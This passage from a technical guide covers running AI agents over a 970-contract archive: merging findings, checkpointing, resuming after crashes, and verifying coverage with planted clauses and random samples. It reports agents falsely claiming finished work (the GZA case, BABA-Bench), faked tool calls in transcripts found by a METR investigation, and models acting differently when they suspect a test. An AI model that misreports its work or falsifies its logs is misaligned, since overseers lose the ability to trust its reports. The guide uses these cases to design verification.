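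Overlapping the parts is useful when a script has to split one long contract. If each part is 4,000 tokens long, a boundary cuts through a 400-token clause about 10% of the time. If each part also repeats the last 400 tokens of the previous one, every clause of that length appears whole in at least one part, and the model reads only about 11% more text.

*ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) merges the parts of a long document in a tree. It groups passages by headings and similar content, so related passages can be merged at the same branch even if they are far apart in the document. Every partial answer has four fields: key information, rationale, answer and confidence. At each branch, a model compares these answers and resolves any conflicts before passing one result upward. LLM×MapReduce (2024) had already used structured fields and confidence scores to combine partial answers, but without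 the tree.

With DeepSeek-R1, an older model, ToM correctly answered 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions about texts averaging 184,000 tokens. LongAgent, an earlier method that processes the parts separately, correctly answered 76. ToM scored slightly lower than LongAgent on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. These tests don't show whether a tree preserves a long list of findings, because each question has one answer. To save tokens, ToM can build its tree from only the passages that look most relevant, which would be a poor choice for an exhaustive search.

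Stronger evidence supports a second pass over extracted facts. Pham and colleagues gave agents 700 short memos, 15 of which contradicted facts in other memos. In one example, a memo names Ms. Lee as the teacher of Algebra 101 and another assigns her to Monday at 9 a.m. Together they contradict a third memo, which puts the course's teacher on Friday at 2 p.m. An agent succeeded only if it identified exactly those 15 memos. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

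| How the model worked | Success rate | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6% | $2.77 |
| OpenCode | 10% | $3.11 |
| Direct reading | 44% | $1.17 |
| RLM | 92% | $7.23 |
| mini-swe-agent | 100% | $0.58 |

In mini-swe-agent, the model collected the facts in a table and wrote a script that combined them and checked every claim. In OpenCode, the model often reread the memos or used separate model calls to check overlapping groups. This cost five times as much and nearly always failed.

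The method depends on extracting the facts correctly. With the same harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 64% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 14%. The memos also state simple relationships that fit well in a table. On another task in the benchmark, finding everyone who met several loosely worded conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42% with mini-swe-agent and 58% when it read the text directly.

For the contracts, the first pass could record references and definitions as well as clauses:

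| Contract | Status | Term defined | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-0117 | No clause | "Control Event": a sale of more than half the shares | |
| C-0118 | Needs a second document | | C-0117, for "Control Event" |

A script can then match each contract with the documents it depends on and send them together to a new worker. The first worker has to record C-0117's definition even though that agreement has no clause of its own, because the script can't match anything if the worker returns only "no clause".

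### Keeping the findings in a file

When an orchestrator passes all information between subagents, it decides which details to pass on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls this an information bottleneck. In its example, a subagent reviewing a program's security finds a flaw in the login system that also affects another subagent's review of the program's architecture. The orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding to the second subagent. The article warns that critical details often get lost after several such handoffs.

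Details also get lost on the way from the orchestrator to the subagents. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models had to build AI applications to a client's requirements, and an orchestrator handed the coding to a subagent. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required detail but never sent it to the subagent. Among the compliance-review builds, those with such a loss averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The true rate of loss is higher, because the researchers separately counted details that reached the subagent only after it had written the code.

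Anthropic describes an alternative in which agents write their findings to a shared store that every agent can read. This removes the bottleneck, but two agents may investigate the same lead, or keep replying to each other's findings without making progress. Workers on the contracts job don't need to read one another's findings. Each can write a separate file for its contract, so no worker overwrites another's findings, and a script can combine the files afterwards.

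The combined file should keep the exact wording of every clause, and the summary should cite each clause by contract number. The report would read "five IT suppliers can terminate after a takeover (C-0118, C-0204, C-0377, C-0590, C-0812)" instead of "several IT suppliers can terminate after a takeover". The reader can then look up the clauses, and a script can check whether all 40 contract numbers appear in the report.

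Without such identifiers, a model has to judge what a summary has left out. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system for summarising large collections of text, has a model look for source claims missing from the summary, called "orphans", and then adds them back. The number of orphans stayed high through every pass and tended to rise. According to the paper, this is partly because the check is deliberately strict and can count a claim as missing when the summary covers it in a more general statement.

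## Saving progress and resuming after an interruption

A job that reads 970 contracts can run for hours, and a crash, a usage limit or a closed laptop may stop it partway. If the script has saved a checkpoint, the job can continue from there. But a restarted job skips everything the checkpoint lists as finished, so a contract listed there by mistake may never be read.

### What a checkpoint has to hold

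The restarted job has to check, for each contract, whether it already has a usable answer, so a count such as "600 done" is not enough.

| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The item list and its version | Finding contracts added since the job began |
| A fingerprint of each contract's files | Finding contracts that have changed |
| The status and full result record of each contract | Skipping finished contracts and building the final report |
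| The text and version of the instructions | Finding answers based on an older definition of the clause |
| The versions of the model and the script | Finding answers affected by a fault that someone discovers later |
| Emails and other actions outside the job | Not doing them twice |

*Work Agents* (2026) recommends a similar record for office tasks, with the agreed requirements, the versions of the sources, pending approvals and completed actions.

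### Why a compacted conversation is not a checkpoint

If the agent runs the loop itself, much of its progress may exist only in the conversation, which compaction turns into a summary. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents continue from such a summary. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped one successful run of each partway, and had 12 models condense the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5.

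Some of these failures would probably have happened anyway. The agent got only as many further steps as the successful run had needed, and a task solved three times can still fail on the fourth attempt. Many of the histories were also short, so a tenth of their length left little room for detail.

Success depended heavily on where the earlier progress was stored. In coding tasks, the agent's edits remained in the project's files, and the success rate rose from 64.0% when the interruption came a quarter of the way through the task to 86.1% when it came three quarters of the way through. In web searches, the findings were mostly in the conversation, and the success rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6% between the same two points. A contract search is like the web searches, because its findings also stay in the conversation unless each answer is saved to a file.

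Agents repeated finished work more often when a summary left out important information. Summaries that presented a tentative finding as settled were more common in runs that ended too early. For the contracts, a summary might shorten "no clause in C-0412 so far, amendments unread" to "no clause in C-0412".

Each further compaction loses more information, like a summary of a summary. *You don't need long context* (2026) suggests keeping every message in a record that the agent can search. Claude Code reopens up to five of the most recently modified files after compaction, but according to Anthropic, it restores only the path of a file over 5,000 tokens. A file of 600 result records at 200 tokens each would be 120,000 tokens long, so the agent would have to reopen it itself.

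Agents resume a task more successfully from structured notes than from prose. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 continue 739 partly finished tasks. It met every requirement in 52.1% of the tasks when given a structured record of facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work, and in 42.8% when given a prose summary of the same length. Some of the prose summaries were cut off to fit the length limit, but the structured record kept a smaller advantage on tasks where this didn't happen.

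Models can still ignore a correct record. In 19 of these tasks, the notes recorded that a customer's address had already been updated, and the model updated it again in 2 of 114 attempts. A script should therefore determine which contracts are left, rather than a model reading the notes.

Good notes seem to reduce the work of resuming a task more than they improve the chance of solving it. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents and had other agents take over. Agents that received notes or the earlier agent's log used 42–63% fewer prompt tokens than those that saw only the project's files, but the share of tasks solved changed less.

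### Save the result first, then mark the contract done

Suppose a script is processing a batch of 50 contracts, C-0401 to C-0450, and crashes while a worker is reading the 31st, C-0431. If the script had already marked C-0431 as done, the restarted job skips it, leaving no answer and no error message. If the script marks a contract as done only after saving its answer, C-0431 is still pending, and the restarted job reads it again.

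The size of the loss depends on how often the script saves:

| How the script saves | "Done" written first | Result written first |
|---|---|---|
| Result and status after each contract | 1 contract lost | 1 contract read again |
| Results one by one, status once per batch | 20 contracts lost | 31 contracts read again |
| Results and status once per batch | 50 contracts lost | 31 contracts read again |

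In the second row, the first 30 answers are safe, but the batch already counts as done, so nobody reads the last 20. In the third row, the first 30 answers are lost too, because they were only in memory. At the cheap model's earlier price of 13 cents per million tokens, rereading 31 contracts costs about 4 cents, while 20 lost contracts would together contain one clause on average.

Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees*, which documents a system for passing messages between programs, calls these two orders "at most once" and "at least once". It also describes saving the output and the program's position in a single transaction, so that a crash leaves both or neither. For the contracts, the script can save the status with the result by making it a field in the result record. If each record is a separate file, the script should write it under a temporary name and rename it when it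 is complete, so that a partial record is never mistaken for a finished one.

A worker may still lock a contract by marking it "running" before starting work on it. After a crash, the script has to change any contracts left as "running" back to "pending", or a job that looks only for pending contracts will skip them.

Reading a contract twice is harmless if the second answer doesn't create a second entry. A script that appends every answer to a spreadsheet could count the same clause twice. Storing answers by contract number prevents this because each contract has only one entry. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has the same result as doing it once.

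Sending an email or paying an invoice is not idempotent, so a different order is safer. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that change business data. The system uses up the approval for an action just before carrying it out, so if it crashes during a payment, a restart can't pay twice. The payment may never have gone through, so the system records the outcome as unknown and stops for someone to look into it. If it recorded the payment as "done" instead, a payment that never went through would be missed.

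A script that emails suppliers could likewise write "sending" before each message and "sent" afterwards. If it finds "sending" without "sent" after a crash, it should check the outbox. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a computer's screen, similarly distinguishes in its summaries between the evidence of having given the command to export a file and that of having seen the saved file.

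Some services can also recognise repeated requests. Temporal is a system that keeps long jobs running through failures. *Activity Definition*, part of its documentation, recommends sending a unique code, called an idempotency key, with each payment. If the same code arrives again, the payment service ignores the request.

### An almost finished list and an empty branch

In *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, a developer describes a case where the to-do list was preserved after an interruption but the work was lost. The developer's system, GZA, gives each coding task its own working copy of the project and instructs the agent not to commit code (save it to the project's history) until the tests pass.

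One agent completed most of its to-do list but reached its turn limit before writing the tests or committing any changes. When the developer resumed the task, the new run received the old list but a clean copy of the project. It postponed step 7 for reasons the developer never worked out, marked step 8 complete and reported success after seven turns. A code review found that the branch contained no changes.

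This agent also followed the "done first" order, ticking off each step when it had written the code, even though the code would become permanent only at the end. The instruction not to commit unfinished code is reasonable for a shared project. It caused the loss only because the agent saved the list after each step but not the code.

The developer made four changes:

- When a task fails, GZA commits whatever the agent has written, skipping any automatic checks that could reject it.
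- A resumed agent compares the branch with the to-do list before continuing.
- GZA keeps the working copy after a task ends, so the developer can inspect it.
- Every attempt gets its own task number. Previously, a resumed run overwrote the logs of the run before it.

The first change helps with a turn limit but not with a power loss, because GZA can't make the final commit once the computer is off. Committing after each step, on a separate branch if necessary, would help in both cases. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by saving the agent's context and working environment together, so that the two match when the agent resumes.

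### What Claude Code repeats

Claude Code saves the result of every agent in a dynamic workflow. When a user relaunches a stopped workflow, the script runs again from the top, and agents that had finished return their saved results without using the model. Agents that were still running start over.

Relaunching a script reruns any agent that failed and every agent the script started after it. In Anthropic's example, a script starts agents A, B, C and D. If B fails, relaunching the script returns A's saved result and reruns B, C and D, even if C and D had finished. Stopping a single agent by hand counts as a failure, but stopping the whole run doesn't.

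This can be expensive for a long list. If each of the 970 agents has a 3% chance of failing, the first failure comes at around the 33rd contract, and relaunching reads almost all the later ones again. Some of those then fail too. Relaunching until every contract has an answer would take about 30 relaunches and more than 14,000 agent runs, while retrying only the failed contracts would take about 30 extra runs. It is better to have each agent also write its record to a file, and then start a new workflow with just the missing contract numbers as input.

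Claude Code also reruns the first agent whose prompt has changed and all the agents after it. Adding a new contract at the top of the list therefore repeats the whole job, but adding it at the end doesn't repeat any finished work. Editing the shared instructions changes every prompt, so the agents reread every contract, which is usually what the user wants.

The comparison covers prompts, and the documentation doesn't mention changes to the files. If a prompt contains only a file name and someone replaces the file, the prompt doesn't change, so the old answer would presumably come back. Including the file's fingerprint in the prompt would prevent this.

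What remains after the user leaves depends on how the session ends:

| What the user does | What happens to the workflow |
|---|---|
| Moves the session to the background | It continues |
| Exits, then resumes the same session | Relaunching it returns the saved results |
| Exits, then starts a new session | It starts over as a new run |
| Reopens a cloud session after its virtual machine has gone | Relaunching it returns the saved results |

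If Claude Code can't find the saved results of a run it is supposed to relaunch, it stops with a "nothing to resume" error. The user then knows that the progress is gone and can decide whether to run the job again from the start.

### How Temporal and LangGraph compare

In Temporal, a developer writes the job as a program and puts each piece of outside work, such as a model call, in a unit called an Activity. Temporal records each Activity's result when it returns. After a crash, the program runs again and reuses the recorded results. If each contract has its own Activity, only B has to be repeated after a failure there, so resuming a long list repeats much less work than in Claude Code. However, the company has to set up Temporal and write the program.

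If a worker finishes a contract but crashes just before reporting the result to Temporal, another worker still has to read the contract again. Temporal therefore advises developers to make every Activity idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, lets the developer choose when to save. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three modes:

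| Mode | When LangGraph saves | What a crash can lose |
|---|---|---|
| "exit" | When the run ends or pauses | All progress since the run started |
| "async" | While the next step runs | Possibly the latest step |
| "sync" | Before the next step starts | Only the step in progress |

A LangGraph program consists of steps called nodes, and a resumed run goes back to the start of the node where it stopped. If one node loops through 50 contracts and crashes at the 31st, the resumed run starts again from the first. To avoid this, the developer can wrap each model call in a "task", whose result LangGraph saves separately. Developers can also combine LangGraph with Temporal, whose *LangGraph integration* can run nodes as Activities.

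Documentation can be wrong about what happens after a crash. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks, not including Temporal. After the operating system killed the program, LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated a finished task, even though the result was already in its database and, according to its documentation, completed steps aren't rerun. Another framework, pydantic-graph, couldn't resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step.

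CrewAI also repeated finished work, despite a similar promise in its documentation. In one test it rebuilt its saved data from the starting values, so the final total looked correct even though the step had run twice. Khan noticed only because a separate log counted each run. Such repeats waste some money in a job that only reads contracts, but if the step had charged a card, the customer would have been charged twice.

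### When the checkpoint is out of date

A checkpoint describes the archive as it was when the job stopped. Suppose the job stops on Friday with 600 of the 970 contracts done. By Monday, someone has added 12 contracts and amended 5 of the 600. A script that uses only the old list will process the remaining 370, but it should process 387 (370 + 12 + 5). An amendment usually arrives as a new file and leaves the original agreement unchanged, so each contract's fingerprint has to cover all of its files. If contract C-0118 depends on a definition in C-0117, both need to be read again when C-0117 changes.

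Editing the instructions partway through a run causes a different problem. Suppose a lawyer decides after 600 contracts that the sale of a supplier's parent company also counts as a change of control. If the script continues from there, the first 600 answers follow the old definition and the other 370 follow the new one, with nothing in the final table to show the difference. If ten contracts have a clause that covers only such indirect sales, about six are probably among the first 600, marked "no clause".

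The script doesn't always have to redo every contract. The new definition is broader, so contracts that met the old one still count, and only the roughly 570 marked "no clause" need to be reread. If the lawyer had made the definition narrower, only the 30 or so with a clause would need rereading. Switching models partway through also produces two standards, even if the instructions stay the same.

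Changing the record format can be just as misleading. An early version of the script might have used "false" both for contracts without the clause and for those it couldn't open. Converting every "false" to "no clause" would then hide the unread contracts. Khan recommends an explicit conversion step before resuming.

Checkpoints also preserve wrong answers. If a fault in the text recognition gave the workers blank pages for the first 100 scans, those contracts will have valid-looking records marked "no clause". Fixing the fault and resuming won't correct these records, because the contracts count as done, whereas starting from scratch would. When someone finds such a fault, the script should reset every record the fault could have affected, which is why the checkpoint includes the script's version. Li and colleagues warn of the same danger when several models take over a task in turn.

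### Checks to run before resuming

The script can make most of these decisions before it calls a model:

```
make sure no earlier copy of the job is still running
list the contracts in the archive again

for each contract on the new list:
    if it has no record, or the record fails the current checks:
        process it
    else if its files, or a contract it depends on, have changed:
        process it and keep the old answer for comparison
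    else if the instructions, model or script have changed:
        process it, unless the change can't affect its answer
    else:
        keep the saved answer

set aside records of contracts that are no longer in the archive
list any emails or other actions with an unknown outcome
print how many contracts it will keep and process, and why
```

The script ignores the old "done" marks and checks for a valid record, so it processes any contract that was marked too early. In the Monday example, with the instructions unchanged, it would print "595 kept, 387 to process: 370 unfinished, 12 new, 5 changed". If the job crashed at contract 600 and the script prints "970 kept, 0 to process", someone can see that the count must be wrong and stop the job before it writes a report.

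Testing a restart before the full run is also worthwhile. The company can start the job on 50 contracts, kill it at the 31st, resume it, and check that there are 50 records with 50 different contract numbers. The test should kill the whole program rather than trigger an error inside it, because in Khan's tests LangGraph kept finished work when it retried after an ordinary error but repeated that work after the program had been killed.

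## Checking that nothing was left out

When the job ends, the agent gives the company a list of 38 contracts with a change-of-control clause and reports that it has reviewed the archive. That report is weak evidence that it checked every contract. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, agents clearly claimed in 717 final summaries that the case was complete, but 233 of those summaries (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

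The person who receives the list can check it in four ways, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Check | Work involved | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the count with an outside total | Minutes | Contracts that never got onto the list | Listed contracts that nobody read |
| Search the tool records | A short script | Contracts the agent never opened or read only in part | Clauses the model read but didn't recognise |
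| Plant known clauses | A few hours of a lawyer's time | Weak points at any stage | Problems with kinds of clause that nobody planted |
| Sample the contracts without a flag | About 50 hours, at ten minutes for each of 300 contracts | Misses of any kind, and roughly how many | Which contracts outside the sample have the clause |

### Comparing the count with an outside total

Reconciliation can't reveal a contract that was never listed. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard on audit sampling, likewise warns that auditors can't find items missing from a company's accounts by sampling the items recorded there. To look for unrecorded sales, it suggests starting from shipping documents, because shipped goods should have a matching recorded sale.

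For supplier contracts, payment records could serve the same purpose. The accounting system lists every supplier the company paid last year, independently of the contract archive. If 15 of those suppliers are missing from the agent's list, someone can look for their contracts. A few may never have signed one, and the payment list will omit any supplier the company didn't pay that year.

### Checking what the agent opened

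A harness can record every tool call and the text it returned, so a script can measure coverage without asking a model. Smyth and colleagues' OverclaimBench counts a file as touched if the agent was shown one unique line from it. By that measure, a keyword search that returned one unique line from each of the 1,000 contracts would count as 100% coverage. The share of lines read is a stricter measure. In OverclaimBench, agents touched every file in 32% of the runs but read every line in only 19%.

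Another problem is that if six contracts use the same template, the lines of its change-of-control clause appear in all six, so the method ignores the lines that matter. The count of characters received in each result record doesn't have this problem.

The records may be incomplete. Some harnesses store subagents' records separately, and a script that overlooks them will list contracts as unopened even though a subagent read them. A log that ends too early is harder to notice because the remaining part looks intact. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a tool that checks for this by comparing the log with a separate count of attempts.

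Signing a log doesn't solve this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. The available records aren't enough to tell whether the agent sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account.

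An agent may falsify its records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had expected a scorer to inspect the transcripts. The harness should therefore write the log somewhere the agent can't edit.

### Planting known clauses

Even a perfect log shows only that the text reached the model. To test whether the agent also recognises the clause and keeps it in the final list, the company can add contracts whose answers it already knows.

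A lawyer could copy 20 contracts that have no change-of-control clause, insert such a clause into each copy, and give the copies ordinary contract numbers. Adding them to a duplicate of the archive before the agent builds its item list tests every stage, not just recognition, which was the easy part for Zhang and colleagues' agents.

If the agent misses a planted clause, the records show where the error occurred. The contract may be missing from the list, have no result, or have a result of "no clause" even though the model received the full text. Also planting a few clauses that resemble the target, such as one about a change of address, helps measure false alarms.

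Five planted clauses are too few. An agent that misses 20% of clauses has a 0.8⁵ chance of finding all five, or 33%.

| Planted clauses | Chance that an agent missing 20% finds them all | Highest plausible miss rate if it finds them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 14% |
| 60 | Almost zero | 5% |

The last column gives the miss rate at which the agent would still have a 5% chance of finding every planted clause. Twenty planted clauses are enough to expose a serious fault, but too few to measure recall precisely. If the agent finds 16 of 20, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%.

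All these figures depend on the planted clauses being as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose 35 of the 50 real clauses use standard wording, of which the agent finds 95%, and 15 use unusual wording, of which it finds 40%. It finds about 39 in total, a recall of 79%. If the lawyer plants only standard clauses, the measured recall will be about 95%. With 14 standard and 6 unusual clauses, it would be about 79% on average. The lawyer can take the wording from contracts the company has already reviewed, and put some clauses in scans, in amendments and on the last pages of long agreements.

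Before the experiment, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model found each planted defect when it saw only the relevant files, that it stopped reporting the defect once they had removed the problem, and that every file they had registered as evidence was necessary. These checks suited an experiment on whether agents read the files, but they also excluded any defect the checking model couldn't recognise. A company that wants to measure the recall of its contract search should have a lawyer decide whether each planted clause is valid, and keep the valid ones even if the model misses them.

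The planted contracts should also look genuine. Smyth and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently if it infers it is being tested, and a supplier called "Test Company Ltd" would be an obvious hint.

### Sampling the contracts without a flag

Planted clauses test the agent on problems that someone thought of. A random sample of real contracts can also reveal problems nobody expected.

Suppose a lawyer confirms that all 38 contracts an agent flagged contain the clause. The lawyer then reads 300 of the remaining 962, chosen at random, and finds the clause in none of them. How many contracts with the clause could the agent still have missed?

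If a share *p* of the 962 contracts contain the clause, the chance that 300 random ones contain none is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is about 5%. A higher share would make a clean sample even less likely, so the company can be 95% confident that the agent missed the clause in at most about 1% of the 962 contracts, or ten. The archive would then contain at most 48 clauses, and recall would be at least 38/48, or 79%.

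Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If a random sample of *n* items contains no misses, the miss rate is probably below 3/*n*. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues recommend the rule for lawsuits in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. It slightly overestimates the possible misses here because the lawyer has read almost a third of the contracts. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of seven misses, which puts recall at 84% or higher.

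In the illustrative job, the agent has actually missed 12 clauses. A sample of 300 would usually contain three or four of them, and it would be clean only about 1% of the time. A smaller sample is much more likely to miss them all:

| Contracts sampled | Most misses likely after a clean sample | Recall is at least | Chance of a clean sample with 12 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 57% | 27% |
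| 200 | 15 | 72% | 6% |
| 300 | 10 | 79% | 1% |
| 500 | 6 | 86% | 0.01% |

If the lawyer finds four clauses among the 300, the best estimate is about 13 misses (4/300 × 962), which gives a recall of 75%. The 95% interval runs from 5 to 29 misses, so recall could be from 57% to 88%. Estimates are this rough whenever the clause is rare. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a lawyer reads 1,500 discarded documents, finds ten relevant ones, and can conclude only that recall is between 41% and 83%.

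The four contracts are useful because they may have something in common. If three are scans, the company can have every scan read again. If someone rewrites the agent's instructions to catch these four clauses, the company needs to test the new instructions on a new sample, since they will naturally do well on the old one.

Sometimes the lawyer can't read a sampled contract, perhaps because the file is damaged. Replacing it with another contract would hide a problem that may affect many contracts. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors ask whether their conclusion would change if they counted the unreadable item as an error. Counting one such contract as an error in an otherwise clean sample means the rule allows about 15 misses instead of ten, and the lower limit for recall falls from 79% to about 71%. If that is too low, someone has to get a readable copy.

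### Drawing the sample from the real archive

The 962 contracts include 30 that are missing from the agent's list. If the lawyer draws the sample from that list instead, those 30 can't be chosen.

Suppose ten of the 12 missed clauses are in unlisted contracts, like the old scans in a separate folder in the earlier example. The list has 970 contracts, so 932 remain after the 38 flagged ones, and only two of those contain a missed clause. A random sample of 300 of these has a 46% chance of including neither. In that case, the lawyer would conclude that recall is at least 79%, when it is really 76%. Even reading all 932 would not find the other ten clauses, because they are in contracts the company has never looked at.

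The lawyer should therefore draw contract numbers from the purchasing register and then look for the files. A registered contract that nobody can find is also a finding. If a small group is suspect, such as the 30 scans, it makes more sense to read the whole group and sample the rest.

### The elusion test and its critics

Lawyers have used this kind of sample for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's requests. An elusion test checks a random sample of the documents a side decided not to hand over. The elusion rate is the share of all those rejected documents that were relevant.

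The elusion rate can be low even when the agent misses many clauses, mainly because few contracts have the clause. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contracts have it, and the agent flags 38 of those and no others. The agent has found 76% of the clauses. Its elusion rate is 12 out of 962, or 1.2%, which people often misread as meaning that it found nearly 99% of them. An agent that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 5%.

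Critics also object to the choice of documents to sample. Review software commonly ranks documents by how relevant they seem, and people read from the top until relevant ones become rare. Many teams then sample only the unread documents, which misses every relevant document that a person read and wrongly rejected.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by the consultant Douglas Forrest, illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as not relevant, and leave four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Samples of the other two groups show that only 225,000 of the accepted documents are really relevant, and that 300,000 of the rejected ones are relevant. The true recall is 225,000/605,000,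 or 37%.

Real reviews show similar gaps. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which 24 people used ranking software on 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. A sample of the documents the software set aside contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection, which put recall at 64%. Forrest also cites a 2024 comparison in which the narrower test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in several cases.

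According to ACEDS, courts in two large cases, over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and over insulin prices, rejected plans to sample only the unread documents. Forrest has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, so he isn't a neutral observer. But *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, from the review software company Relativity, also recommends that users who are unsure choose the version that samples all documents. Not every court uses "elusion test" to mean a sample of only unread documents. In a 2023 dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck, the court's special master included documents that reviewers had read and rejected, according to the law firm Sidley.

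AI agents can create the same two groups, for example by using a keyword screen to set aside 700 contracts and having subagents read the other 300. If the lawyer samples only the 700, a clean result shows only that the screen worked. The sample also has to include contracts that a subagent read and marked "no clause", and any that a stronger model later removed from the list. Sampling from all 962 contracts covers these automatically.

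### Who reads the sample

The arithmetic is right only if the lawyer recognises every clause in the sample. In the Redgrave study, the expert marked 73 of 1,000 documents as relevant. The researchers then showed him the AI's reasoning for documents he had rejected, and he changed his mind about ten of them. If all ten were really relevant, he had missed 10 of 83, or 12%. If the lawyer missed clauses at that rate, the limit after a clean sample would rise from ten contracts to about 11. The effect is much larger if the lawyer and the agent overlook the same clauses.

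The AI may also have persuaded the expert to accept irrelevant documents. Cameron points out that the study can't distinguish the two possibilities, because no second expert checked the changes. Either way, the lawyer should read the contracts before seeing the agent's answers. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) states that recall estimates are valid only if the assessments are independent, and that reviews in lawsuits seldom meet this condition.

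Hiding the agent's answers isn't enough if the lawyer knows that every contract in the pile is supposed to have no clause. The company can fix this by shuffling the 38 flagged contracts in with the 300 others. The lawyer then has to read all 338 with the same care, and the company checks the flags for false alarms in the same pass. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest a second pass, in which the reviewer looks at every disagreement with the original answer and logs any decision that changes.

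### What a checking agent adds

Fifty hours of a lawyer's time is expensive, so a company may prefer to have another agent check the work. A checking agent with a fresh context window won't inherit mistakes from the first agent's summaries if it gets the original files. It should receive the question and the contract but not the first agent's answer, for the same reason the lawyer shouldn't see it.

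A checker that runs on the same model has the same abilities, even with a fresh context. Suppose the agent read all 12 contracts whose clauses it missed, but was careless with three and didn't recognise the wording in the other nine. A second reading by the same model might find the three but would probably miss the nine again, as happened in Tal and colleagues' repeated security scans. A capture-recapture estimate based on the two readings would also leave out most of the nine.

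As with repeated bug searches, changing the model or the question helps, for example to "Does anything in this contract depend on who owns either party?" The company can test a checker on the planted clauses that the first agent missed. If the checker finds none of them, its approval is weak evidence that nothing was left out.

Checking agents are better suited to comparing a report with records than to working out what was covered. In OverclaimBench, code listed the untouched files for the model that judged the reports, so the model didn't have to search a long transcript or estimate coverage.

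*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a more detailed tool for tracing a claim to the work behind it. The tool runs alongside Codex and saves the session's messages, tool calls and results. A model groups these records into steps and phases, and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a statement in the final report and open the files and commands that support it.

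In one of the paper's two examples, an agent added a function to a software library and reported a passing test run. From the links, the reviewer could see that the first test run had covered the function's normal behaviour, and that the agent had only later added a safeguard for missing data, with its own test. For the contracts, links could lead from the claim "C-0118 has a change-of-control clause" to the quotation and then to the file the subagent opened.

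Ordinary code saves the records, but the model's groups and links can be incomplete or wrong, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They report no measurements of accuracy or time saved. The method also works only for claims that appear in the report, so the reviewer still needs the item list to notice that a contract is missing.

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured unsupported answers in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*. They gave search agents 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three conditions. A contract search can have such conditions too, for example that the contract is still in force, that a sale of the parent company counts, and that the supplier may terminate. A separate model went through each agent's searches and recorded whether the evidence supported each condition and whether the agent believed it was met.

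The agents often answered before confirming every condition. They claimed support they didn't have, overlooked evidence against the answer, repeated searches that found nothing new, or never looked at one of the conditions. Even the best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, left at least one condition unconfirmed in 52% of its answers. In 19% of all cases its answer was correct but not fully checked, so grading the answers alone would not have revealed the problem. People who reviewed the model's decisions about which answers lacked support agreed with them 93% of the time.

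Ko and colleagues then gave the agents a running list of the conditions they had and hadn't confirmed. The table shows the results for an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025.

| Version | Correct answers | Answers with an unconfirmed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| Made to search for longer | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| Given the running list | 50.7% | 49.8% |

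Making the agent search for longer reduced unconfirmed answers almost as much as the list did, but it took about 27 extra turns per question and hardly improved accuracy. The list helped Tongyi DeepResearch much less, lowering its unconfirmed answers only from 52.1% to 51.4%. These are older models, and the questions require specific answers rather than everything in a collection. The experiment supports having a worker record separate evidence for each condition of a clause, but it doesn't show that a tracker would make an agent open more contracts.

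### A coverage statement

The final report should include the numbers from all these checks, so readers can see what the list of 38 contracts is based on. In the example job, suppose the register also had 40 entries that the company excluded, the agent found 16 of 20 planted clauses, and the lawyer found four clauses in the sample.

| | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the purchasing register | 1,040 | Register |
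| Excluded | 40 | Item list: 25 customer contracts, 15 exact copies |
| Missing from the agent's list | 30 | Comparison with the register |
| Listed for processing | 970 | Item list |
| Read to the end | 900 | Tool log |
| Read only in part | 41 | Tool log |
| Failed, no result | 29 | Result records |
| Clauses found by the agent and confirmed | 38 | Lawyer |
| Planted clauses found | 16 of 20 | Separate test on a copy of the archive |
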